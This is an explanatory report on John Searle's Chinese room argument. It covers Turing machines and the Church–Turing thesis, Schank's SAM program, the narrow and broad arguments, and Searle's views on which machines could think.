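# Searle's Chinese room argument and the machines it applies to

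## What are programs, digital computers and Turing machines?

John Searle (1932–2025) was an American philosopher of language and mind who taught at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1980 he argued that a computer could not understand a language just by running the right program. His argument rests on an imagined case, the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts the argument among the best known in recent philosophy.

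In Searle's argument, a program is a finite list of exact instructions that refer to symbols only by their shape. In 1936, before programmable electronic computers existed, the English mathematician Alan Turing worked out what such lists can do.

### A Turing machine at work

Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) describes a simple imaginary machine. A paper tape runs through it, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or are blank. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions, now usually called states. Only its current state and the content of the scanned square determine what it does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state.

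Turing's first example machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. It has four states and starts in state 1 on a blank tape.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The machine starts in state 1, scanning a blank square. It prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. There it scans another blank, moves right without printing and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4. In state 4 it moves right again without printing and returns to state 1. The tape now holds 0, blank, 1, blank, and the cycle repeats. Turing kept every other square free for the rough notes that longer calculations need.

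This machine only scans blank squares, so the example doesn't show how a scanned symbol can affect what a machine does. Turing also gave a shorter table for the same sequence, with one state and three rules, which allows several moves in one step. If the scanned square is blank, the machine prints 0. If it contains 0, the machine moves two squares right and prints 1. If it contains 1, the machine moves two squares right and prints 0. Each printed symbol therefore determines the next one. Both tables produce the same figures, so you can't tell from the figures alone which table a machine is using.

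Neither table requires 0 and 1 to be numbers. If someone replaced every 0 with a triangle and every 1 with a circle, in the rules as well as on the tape, the machine would run exactly as before.

### The clerk with pencil and paper

Turing designed his machine as an idealised picture of a human clerk. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that many thousands of people did this work by rote in business, government and research.

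Turing imagined the clerk writing on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book, and argued that a single strip of squares would do just as well. The clerk uses a finite number of different symbols, because with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. Turing limited the number of the clerk's states of mind for much the same reason. The clerk can also take in only so much at a glance. Few people can tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without comparing them figure by figure.

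Turing then broke the clerk's work down into steps too simple to divide further, such as changing one symbol or looking at another square nearby. What the clerk does at each step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind. A machine with one state for each state of mind can therefore do the same job. Turing also found a way to replace the states of mind with a written note of instructions. The note and the symbols already on the paper together determine how the work continues.

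### The universal machine

A table of rules can itself be written as a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape. In Turing's code, a state is written as D followed by some number of As, a symbol as D followed by some number of Cs, and a blank as D alone. The top row of the table above becomes DADDCRDAA, which means state 1 (DA), blank (D), print 0 (DC), move right (R), go to state 2 (DAA). Four such strings, separated by semicolons, describe the whole machine.

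Turing designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. The universal machine keeps a record of the other machine's state and tape contents on its own tape. It searches the description for the rule that fits the latest record, marks that rule, writes the resulting record, and searches again. These steps only require comparing and copying strings of letters. The universal machine's own table never changes, so to give it a new task, one changes the description on the tape.

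Modern computers hold instructions and data together in a memory, and a control mechanism reads the instructions and carries them out. This is why someone can use the same laptop for accounts and chess without rewiring it.

### The Church–Turing thesis

How much can machines of this kind work out? The usual answer is the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the mid-1930s. It is a claim about what logicians call effective methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets four conditions for a method to be effective:

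- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- it produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake;
- a human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil;
- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication meets all four. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any mathematical function whose values can be found by an effective method. Put less formally, a Turing machine can work out anything that a person can work out by following exact rules.

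Conversely, a person could follow any Turing machine's table by hand without any ingenuity, because the table is itself a list of exact instructions.

The thesis is a very well supported claim rather than an ordinary theorem. "Effective method" is an informal idea, so anyone trying to prove the thesis would first have to make the idea precise and then persuade others that they had done so correctly. Turing conceded that all arguments on the point were bound to be appeals to intuition. One reason for confidence is that Church's definition, which did not mention machines, picks out the same functions as Turing's, and so do the later definitions that other logicians proposed. Some critics have replied that equivalent definitions might all share one mistake. That objection has less force against Turing's analysis of the clerk, which is based directly on what a person with pencil and paper can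 do.

The Church–Turing thesis is about what a human being can work out by following rules. It does not imply that a Turing machine can match every possible machine or reproduce every physical process. Some writers also use the name for these broader claims, which need their own arguments.

### From the clerk to the digital computer

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing explained digital computers as machines intended to do whatever a human computer could do. He pictured a person with a book of rules, no authority to depart from them, and an unlimited supply of paper. In the machine, a store replaces the paper and the rulebook, an executive unit performs the individual operations, and a control keeps them in the right order. An instruction might be 6809430217, where the last two digits are a code for addition. It means that the machine should add the number in position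 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the answer back in 4302.

Such machines jump from one definite state to another. Turing pointed out that, strictly speaking, nothing physical does this, because everything moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off. For most purposes people can ignore these positions, and they can also ignore the intermediate states of a digital computer's parts.

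With enough storage, and ignoring speed, one digital computer can imitate any machine that works in this stepwise way. Turing concluded that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. His example was the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never completed. It would have run on wheels and cards, yet it belonged to the same class as the electronic machines of 1950, so Turing argued that using electricity could have no theoretical importance. In this report, a digital computer is any machine that works in separate steps on separate symbols and can compute only what a Turing machine can.

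A person can also run a computer program by hand. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing called a program run this way a "paper machine", and he mentioned having written one that played chess. No existing computer could run his chess rules, so he ran them himself. According to *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"* (2017), each move took him more than half an hour. He chose each move by adding up points. A pawn earned 0.2 points for each rank it had advanced, a check was worth half a point, and a threat of checkmate was worth a full point. The program beat a beginner and lost to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie.

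The procedure does not require any knowledge of chess, although Turing's own games don't show this, because he could play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person running the program need not know the game, or even know that a game is going on. That person can write down a string such as "N–QB7" without knowing that the opponent will read it as a knight move. Searle's imagined case is arranged the same way, with Chinese in place of chess. This report uses the word *operator* for the person who follows the rules.

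### Symbols, meaning and the mind

The chess example contains the distinction between syntax and semantics, on which Searle's argument depends. **Syntax** is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. A library assistant who knows no Greek can do the purely syntactic task of shelving Greek books in alphabetical order by matching the letters on the spines against a chart. **Semantics** is what symbols or thoughts mean, or what they are about. A red flag on a beach has a semantics only for people who have learned that it means danger.

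Philosophers use **intentionality** to mean the property of being about something, which covers much more than intending to do things. A desire for a piece of chocolate has intentionality because it is about the chocolate. A stomach ache may have the same cause, but it is much less clear that the ache is about anything.

**Functionalism** is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. The standard comparison is with a door stop. A rubber wedge, a brick or an old shoe can be a door stop, as long as it holds the door. Similarly, a functionalist thinks of pain as whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing, complaint and efforts to make it stop. On this view, a creature without human nerves could be in pain if something in it played that role.

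**Computationalism** is the view that mental states are computational states. On this view, when a passenger counts her coins and decides that she has enough for the bus, her thinking is a computation, like the ticket machine's addition but far more complicated. Many computationalists are also functionalists. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, and that this role is the part it plays in processing information.

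If that is right, then mental states are implementation-independent, meaning that every physical system running the same program has the same mental states, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has discussed a computer built from buckets of water, and a computationalist has to accept that it could have thoughts if it ran the right program. Some people regard this as a discovery about minds, and others as a reason to reject computationalism.

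### Implementing, simulating and two kinds of architecture

Implementing a program or process means carrying it out in a physical system. Simulating something means computing a description of what it does, without necessarily doing it in the same way. For example, some biochemical systems work by steps in which an enzyme binds to a particular molecule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a universal Turing machine can calculate how such a system will behave but cannot perform those steps. The machine only manipulates symbols on a tape, so it has no molecules to bind.

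The gap between a simulation and what it simulates is sometimes small. A phone app that imitates a pocket calculator really does sums, because all we need from a calculator is the right answer. The universal machine is even closer to the machine it imitates, since it writes out every stage of that machine's work in order. Whether a simulation also produces the real thing therefore depends on what is being simulated. Much of the disagreement over Searle's argument is about whether understanding is more like addition or more like the action of an enzyme.

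People use "architecture" to mean two things, which causes confusion. **Software architecture** is how a program is organised. **Physical architecture** is how the machine itself works, for example as a digital chip, an analog circuit (which works with continuously varying quantities) or living tissue.

Since Searle wrote, neural networks have largely replaced the software architecture that most AI used. In Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright describes the older approach as built on formal rules for manipulating symbols, which a person could read and understand. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some more than others, and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes them in as rules. Someone who inspected the network would find very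 long lists of numbers and little they could read as a statement about the world.

On an ordinary chip, though, those numbers are symbols stored in memory, and the chip multiplies and adds them by following exact instructions, just as it would for an older AI program. A neural network running on such a chip therefore differs from older AI in its software architecture, not its physical architecture. The physical architecture would change if engineers built the same network as an analog circuit, with voltages in place of the stored numbers.

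## What happens in the Chinese room, and what is it meant to prove?

By the late 1970s some AI researchers were saying their programs could understand English. Searle took his main example from Yale University, where the AI researcher Roger Schank, the psychologist Robert Abelson and their colleagues had built SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program that answered questions about short stories.

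### The program that read restaurant stories

A script is a standard sequence of events in a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, a customer sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. People telling stories about restaurants skip most of these steps, and listeners fill them in.

Lehnert (1975), in *What Makes SAM Run?*, described how SAM filled them in. In one story, John goes to a restaurant, gets a menu from the hostess and orders lobster. The service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions eating, but when asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster". When asked whether he enjoyed it, SAM printed "Probably".

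SAM matched each sentence of the story to its restaurant script and filled in the steps between them. This produced a chain of states and actions in which each state made the next action possible. Eating came between ordering and tipping in the chain, so SAM added that John ate the lobster he had ordered. For some "why" questions, SAM used a list of goals. When asked why John paid the bill, it looked up the goal that follows paying and printed "So he could leave."

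The script also had alternative paths for common mishaps, such as a restaurant with no free tables. According to the university lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text*, SAM could handle a story in which John is served a burnt hamburger and walks out. It explained that he hadn't eaten the hamburger because it was overdone and hadn't paid because he was angry.

Searle (1980) used a similar pair of stories in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. In the other, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, anyone who knows restaurants will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, even though neither story includes the answer. Schank's programs could do the same.

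Scripts had obvious limits. Schank and Abelson wrote in *Plans* that if all stories consisted of scripts, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge. But nobody could write a script for every possible story. Another script program, FRUMP, processed the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere" and reported an earthquake. Searle imagines a program that gives perfect answers, so his argument does not rely on such errors.

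### Strong and weak AI

Searle distinguished two views of what such programs achieve. **Weak AI** is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state their hypotheses precisely and test them. He did not object to this view. **Strong AI** is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains human understanding. On this view, SAM understands the hamburger story, and its workings help explain how people understand it.

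Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank himself. In a 1978 explanation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank used "understand" to mean that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story, which it could. But the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made a bolder claim in 1963. According to Searle, they wrote that computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings, and he said this was the sort of claim he wanted to consider.

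The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), he complained that nobody was quite ready to accept the label "strong AI" for their own position. He thought Searle should have aimed at computationalism, which many people did hold. The difference matters less than it might seem, because computationalists must also accept that any computer running the right program would understand Chinese.

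Searle later stressed how strong this commitment is. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, he imagined a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. Supporters of strong AI have to say that this computer *must* have thoughts if it runs the right program, not just that it *might*, because in their view there is nothing more to having thoughts than that. One clear exception would therefore refute them.

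### Three batches of Chinese

Searle suggested testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. So he imagined himself in the computer's place, as the operator, alone in a locked room. The operator knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles.

The people outside give the operator a large batch of Chinese writing. Then they send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, for matching its symbols to the other two batches and choosing which Chinese symbols to send back. The operator understands the rules as well as any native speaker of English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes.

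The people outside have their own names for all this, which the operator doesn't know:

| What the operator handles | What the people outside call it |
|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese | a script |
| Second batch of Chinese | a story |
| Third batch of Chinese | questions |
| Chinese symbols sent back | answers to the questions |
| Rules in English | the program |

These are the parts of Schank's program. In later versions Searle dropped the three batches and put the symbols in baskets, so that the case no longer resembled one particular program. The operator might follow a rule to take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another. In an example from Searle (1990), *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, someone uses the symbols to ask what the operator's favourite colour is. The operator passes out symbols that mean blue, with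 green a close second, without knowing that the conversation is about colours.

In the 1980 version, the operator, a native English speaker, also receives stories and questions in English and answers the questions in the ordinary way. Eventually the operator becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that the Chinese answers look exactly like a native speaker's. Someone outside who reads both sets of answers will find them equally good, even though the operator understands the English questions and answers the Chinese ones only by matching shapes.

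Searle also used this contrast against the Turing test. Turing had proposed in 1950 that people should count a computer as intelligent if it could pass for a human in a typed conversation. The operator passes such a test in both languages but understands only one. Searle concluded that passing the test does not guarantee understanding.

### Leibniz's mill and Dneprov's stadium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar cases imagined by two earlier writers. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill. A visitor who walked inside would see parts pushing on one another but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz meant this to count against every purely physical account of the mind, so it would also apply to an enlarged brain. Searle's target is narrower, because he thinks brains are machines that think.

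In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published "The Game", a story in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers, each passing the result to someone nearby. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. It's hardly surprising that no student understood the sentence, since each did only a tiny part of the work, but Searle's operator carries out every step alone.

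### The narrow argument

The room supports a short argument against strong AI, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the narrow argument:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese.
2. The operator could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Suppose strong AI is true, and call the program C. By the first premise, the operator understands Chinese if they run C, but by the second premise, they could run C without understanding any Chinese. These can't both be true, so anyone who accepts the second premise has to reject strong AI.

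Searle allowed the operator any program at all, because a defender might otherwise reply that he had picked the wrong one. However good the program is, it is still a list of rules for handling shapes, and he thought a person could follow those rules without learning what the shapes mean. The argument can therefore be repeated for every program a defender proposes.

It also doesn't matter that nobody has sat in such a room, because the second premise is about what could happen. Strong AI covers possible cases as well as actual ones. If running C is all there is to understanding Chinese, then nobody could run C without understanding Chinese.

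The evidence for the second premise is that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, which Searle thought was quite obvious. He then argued that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the operator lacks. Critics who make the systems reply agree that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, but say the whole system of operator, rules and paper does.

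Searle made a weaker claim about the other half of strong AI, the idea that programs explain human understanding. The room was meant to show that a program is not enough for understanding, but a program might still be part of what happens when a person understands a story. Searle admitted he had not shown this to be false, and said only that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

### The broad argument

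The narrow argument is about understanding a language. In 1984 Searle offered a more general argument about minds, and Searle restated it in *Scientific American* in 1990 with the premises as numbered axioms:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

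If handling shapes were "constitutive of" meaning, meaning would consist in handling shapes. The third premise rules this out, along with the idea that handling shapes is enough to guarantee meaning.

Searle regarded the first premise as part of what people mean by a program, since a program's rules never depend on what the symbols stand for. He supported the second with familiar examples, such as thinking about Kansas City or wanting a cold beer. Even if such thoughts pass through the mind as strings of words, they are about Kansas City or beer only because the words mean something to the thinker.

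To see why the conclusion follows, suppose that some program were enough for a mind. Minds have semantics, so the program would also be enough for semantics. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would be enough for semantics, which contradicts the third premise. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises, and some critics reject the first when it is applied to a program running on a physical machine.

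The Chinese room supports the third premise. The operator has all the syntax a program can supply but still has no idea what the symbols mean. The room doesn't support the other two premises, but they don't need its support if Searle is right that one is a definition and the other an obvious fact.

Searle was inconsistent about how much the third premise depends on the room. In *Can Computers Think?* he called the premise a conceptual truth and wrote that the point of the room was to remind people of something they already knew. In the *Scientific American* article he wrote that the room had "demonstrated" the premise, and a few lines later that at one level the premise was true by definition. He called it a "simple logical truth" in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, also from 1990.

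If the premise is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, and a critic could dismiss the room without weakening the broad argument. If the premise might have turned out false, the room is evidence for it, and objections to the room count against both arguments. The definition also proves less than Searle wanted. If "syntax" means shapes considered apart from any meaning, then syntax contains no meaning, but it doesn't follow that a system could never come to have meanings by handling shapes.

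Searle had another reason for the premise. He imagined the operator getting bored and deciding to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess. Someone looking through the window might take them for predictions about the stock market. Each reading fits the same shapes and rules, so they can't determine which is correct. Unlike the original story, this argument doesn't depend on what the operator feels or fails to understand.

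### Why zero, and not a little?

Critics often told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and that sometimes there is no plain fact about whether somebody understands. He agreed. He could understand stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. But his argument only needed clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence.

Searle insisted that the computer's understanding of Chinese is "zero," rather than partial like his own understanding of German. A person with poor German knows what some of the words mean, but the operator doesn't know what a single Chinese symbol means. A better rulebook wouldn't change that. It could only improve the answers, which are already as good as a native speaker's. In 1990 Searle compared the computer to someone who isn't playing American football at all, rather than to a player who has got only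 as far as the 40-yard line.

People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open or that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. Searle thought they talk this way because tools serve human purposes, so it feels natural to describe a tool as if it had purposes and beliefs. He did not object to this. But he thought that if computers understood stories only in the sense that a door understands instructions from its photoelectric cell, the question of whether computers understand would not be worth discussing.

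"Zero" therefore applies to literal understanding, in which a person knows what words mean, and not to Schank's technical sense of the word. SAM did build causal chains, and a program could be better or worse at building them. A researcher who uses "understand" in Schank's sense can say that programs understand to some degree without contradicting Searle.

### Simulated rain

Searle was puzzled that anyone had expected a simulation of understanding to understand. He pointed out that nobody thinks a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm will leave everyone drenched. In 1990 he added that nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. A simulation needs only the right input, the right output and a program that turns one into the other, so a computer can simulate a rainstorm without the water needed to duplicate one.

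These examples show that a simulation can lack the most important feature of what it simulates, but not that understanding is like rain in this respect. A defender of strong AI can reply that understanding is more like addition, because a simulated calculator produces real sums. The usual argument is that minds and computers both process information, whereas rainstorms don't, so a computer running the same program as a mind would be doing exactly what the mind does.

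Searle replied that "information processing" can mean two things. When a person works out a sum, processing information includes knowing what the numerals mean. A computer that prints "4" in response to "2 plus 2 equals?" doesn't know that "4" means four, so it doesn't process information in this sense. The phrase can also mean only taking something in, changing it and putting something out. Computers do that, but so do stomachs and thermostats, and even rainstorms if described loosely enough.

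This reply depends on Searle's other arguments. A defender of strong AI would dispute that a computer with the right program has no idea what "4" means, and the rainstorm comparison gives them no new reason to agree. The comparison is more useful as a warning that someone who builds a convincing simulation of understanding still has to explain why it should count as understanding.

### From understanding to consciousness

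The 1980 paper is mainly about understanding and intentionality and mentions consciousness only in passing. Consciousness became more prominent in Searle's later versions. In *Can Computers Think?* he listed it with thoughts, feelings and emotions among the things a computer cannot duplicate by running a program. He opened his 1990 article by asking whether a machine can have conscious thoughts. In a 2010 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the Chinese room had demonstrated that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

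The original argument doesn't directly support that conclusion, as the encyclopedia points out. The operator is conscious the whole time, so the room isn't an example of a program running without consciousness, and it can't show that running a program never produces any. At most, it shows that running the program doesn't give the operator the particular experience of understanding Chinese.

Consciousness also matters to the original case. Searle's evidence that the operator doesn't understand Chinese is that the operator can tell the symbols are meaningless to them. Harnad argues that Searle's argument therefore works only if understanding is a conscious state, which people can truthfully report having or lacking. If someone could understand a language unconsciously, the operator might understand Chinese without knowing it.

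Harnad finds that possibility implausible. He accepts that people can have brief unconscious knowledge, as when someone can't recall a phone number but their fingers can still dial it. But he denies that anyone would call it understanding a language if a person exchanged letters for a lifetime without knowing what any of them meant. He also thinks that talk of unconscious mental states makes sense only for beings that are otherwise conscious, which would exclude a toaster.

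That is a good account of how people normally use the word "understand". It's less persuasive to someone whose theory separates understanding from consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a person could say a program produces understanding without any consciousness. They could also imagine a robot that is as conscious as a dog but understands no language. The operator's experience in the room is evidence about conscious understanding, and it doesn't rule out either possibility.

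## Which machines did Searle rule out, and which did he allow?

In *Scientific American* in 1990, Searle wrote that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". He had already explained in 1980 which machines he thought could think. Many summaries present the Chinese room as an argument that computers cannot think, which is broader than Searle's own conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, introduces it as an attempt to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future.

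### The questions at the end of the 1980 paper

Searle closed the 1980 paper by asking and answering a series of questions. The first was whether a machine could think, and he answered that obviously one could, because people are such machines. In 1990 he explained that by "machine" he meant any physical system that can perform certain functions, which includes a human body as well as a lathe.

He then asked whether a machine built by people could think. He thought that if engineers could build a nervous system sufficiently like a human one, with neurons and the fibres that connect them, it would obviously be able to think. He reasoned that anyone who exactly duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects. He added that a machine using different chemical principles might also think.

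For Searle, whether a digital computer can think depends on what "digital computer" means. If it means anything that can correctly be described as running a program, then people are digital computers, and since people think, some digital computers think.

Searle answered no only to the next question, whether something could think or understand "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program". He called this the right question and complained that people usually confused it with one of the others. His reason was that handling symbols by their shapes doesn't give them any meaning. He held that whatever meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it.

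### What "solely in virtue of" means

Wearing a white coat isn't enough to make someone a doctor, as an actor in one shows. But the actor doesn't show that nobody in a white coat is a doctor, since some people in white coats have been to medical school.

In the Chinese room, the operator runs the program without understanding Chinese, so understanding Chinese must take more than running the program. Something else that runs the program might still understand Chinese for a different reason. Searle gave an example himself. If Chinese speakers turned out, by some miracle, to be running exactly Schank's program, they would still understand Chinese. But the program wouldn't be what made them understand it, because an English speaker or a set of water pipes could run the same program and understand no Chinese.

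When Searle restated the argument, he still applied it only to the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. In a 1999 version quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that if the operator doesn't understand Chinese by running the program, then no other digital computer does "solely on that basis". He told Almond (2009), in an interview for the website Machines Like Us, that a machine might manipulate zeros and ones and "also be thinking for some other reason".

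### Is everything a digital computer?

Near the end of the 1980 paper, Searle responds to some defenders of strong AI who hoped to support their view by showing that the brain is a digital computer. He replies that of course it is, because everything is. This seems to contradict the rest of the paper, because if everything is a digital computer and no digital computer can think, then nothing can think, including people.

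Searle believed that some digital computers think, if "digital computer" loosely means anything that can be described as running a program. He wrote that even his stomach could be described as processing information, and so as running any number of programs. In this sense laptops, stomachs and brains are all digital computers, and brains think. This doesn't contradict his claim that running a program could not be enough to explain why any of them thinks.

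In a 1990 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith objected that this sense was far too loose. He pointed out that a computer can simulate the weather, a landing aeroplane or digestion, but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate aeroplanes, so being easy to simulate does not make something a computer.

That complaint is fair. A stricter definition, which requires separate steps on separate symbols, would include laptops but not stomachs. It might also exclude brains, and Searle would then lose his quick proof that some digital computers think. But he would keep his answer to the question he cared about, because whether running a program is enough for understanding doesn't depend on how many things run programs.

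Searle's argument is therefore about what explains understanding, and it doesn't determine which objects can understand. It implies that if a laptop understands anything, its program is not the whole reason. It implies the same about a human brain, and in 1990 Searle explicitly concluded that brains cannot produce mental phenomena solely by running a program.

Searle's claim that a computer running Schank's program has zero understanding needs the further assumption that nothing else about the computer makes it understand. In 1980 he simply wrote that the computer has nothing more than the operator has. In 1990 he discussed the point separately, saying that his own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and that there was no logical reason why they could not also give off consciousness. He thought the idea was scientifically "out of the question", but he did not claim that the Chinese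 room refuted it.

A supporter of strong AI couldn't appeal to the possibility that a computer might be conscious because of its physical features, since strong AI treats those features as irrelevant. Still, Searle's belief that ordinary computers understand nothing rests partly on a judgement about their hardware, which he did not argue for in the article.

### The many mansions reply

Some critics at Berkeley gave what Searle called the many mansions reply. They said that he was arguing only against the technology of the day, and that his argument assumes AI is only about analog and digital computers. If understanding depends on special causal processes, they argued, engineers will eventually build devices that have those processes, and those devices will be artificial intelligence.

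Searle said he had no real objection to the reply, except that it redefines strong AI as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. He had found the original claim interesting because it was precise. It held that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements, meaning elements identified by their shapes alone. Under the new definition, he no longer has a definite claim to test.

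Searle's argument gives no reason to believe that a thinking machine is impossible, which matters to anyone who wants to build one and doesn't mind what makes it think. Most people would call such a machine AI. Building one out of new materials, using new processes, would not refute Searle.

The reply mentions both analog and digital computers, and it is unclear whether Searle meant to cover both. He attributed the wording to a critic and did not correct it. But he said he was challenging a claim about formally defined elements, and the varying voltages in an analog computer need not be divided into separate symbols.

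His exchange with Maynard Smith does not settle the question. Maynard Smith had given matchsticks and bits of string as examples of analog computers. Searle answered that if those are analog computers, then almost anything can be one, just as almost anything can be a digital computer. Maynard Smith replied that analog and digital computers are different. People can use an adjustable electrical circuit to compute how a mechanical system will behave, but the circuit is not a digital computer. To extend the Chinese room to such a circuit, Searle would have to show that an operator following rules could do everything relevant that the circuit does. He did not attempt this in the paper or in his letter.

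### Causal powers

Searle thought that programs lack the **causal powers** of brains, his term for whatever in brains produces understanding and other mental states. He wrote that he could understand English because he was an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, which under certain conditions can cause perception, action, understanding and learning. He argued that symbols by themselves can only bring about the next step of the program while the machine is running.

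In 1990 Searle gave thirst as an example of a mental event with specific causes in the brain. At least some kinds of thirst occur when a small molecule called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Searle thought that, as far as anyone knows, every mental event has specific causes like these, from feeling thirsty to thinking about a mathematical theorem.

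This is part of his **biological naturalism**, the view that biological processes in the brain cause mental states, which are themselves features of the brain. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he compared consciousness to the solidity of a table, which is a feature of the whole table and not a separate thing added to the wood.

Searle added "Brains cause minds" to his axioms in 1990 and concluded that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. He meant this to be trivial. To drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does, an electric engine needs at least the same power output, but that requirement leaves open how it should work. In his letter he called the point a tautology and gave the example of aeroplanes, which don't need feathers but must share with birds the power to overcome gravity.

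A supporter of strong AI could agree so far, and say that the relevant power of brains is the power to run the right program. Searle ruled this out with his earlier conclusion that no program is sufficient for a mind. He could then conclude that an artificial brain would have to duplicate the relevant powers of a real one, and could not do so just by running a program. The case against strong AI therefore still depends on the Chinese room and the claim about syntax and semantics, since the point about causal powers adds no independent argument.

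Searle called it an empirical question whether other materials could have these powers. Martians might have beliefs and thoughts even if their brains were made of different stuff. He compared this to asking whether a substance chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. To answer either question, scientists would have to learn which properties of chlorophyll or the brain matter, and whether another substance has them. Nobody yet knows which properties of the brain matter for understanding. In 1990 Searle wrote that it might or might not be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

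In the 1980 paper, however, Searle dismissed toilet paper, small stones, water pipes and wind as "the wrong kind of stuff" for a mind. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to make a computer from the first two. But if it is an empirical question which materials can produce understanding, Searle needed evidence to exclude these. The Chinese room doesn't provide any, because it is about programs rather than materials.

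Maynard Smith raised a related difficulty. Searle had denied saying that being made of transistors prevents a computer from being conscious, but he had also rejected the idea that consciousness depends on how a system's units are arranged and behave. Maynard Smith asked what else it could depend on. Searle could answer that it depends on particular causal properties, which neurons have and transistors may or may not share. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a given machine has those properties.

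Searle thought the brain was a machine. He accused his opponents of a form of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, because they thought the mind was a program with no essential connection to the brain. He told Almond that the trouble with a computer was that it was "not enough of a machine". He said that the processes in a brain involve transfers of energy, like those in other machines, while computation is an abstract mathematical process that people have found ways to carry out on machines.

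### Did Searle change his mind?

Searle defended the argument for more than thirty years, and his view of which machines might think barely changed. In his 1990 letter he denied concluding that "a computer can't be conscious" or that "only systems made of neurons can be conscious". In the 2009 interview, Almond asked him about critics who thought he was biased towards humans or carbon-based life. Searle answered that people already know an artificial heart can pump blood without biological tissue. He saw no logical or philosophical obstacle to an artificial brain that caused consciousness, although nobody knew how much the brain's way of doing so depended on its biology.

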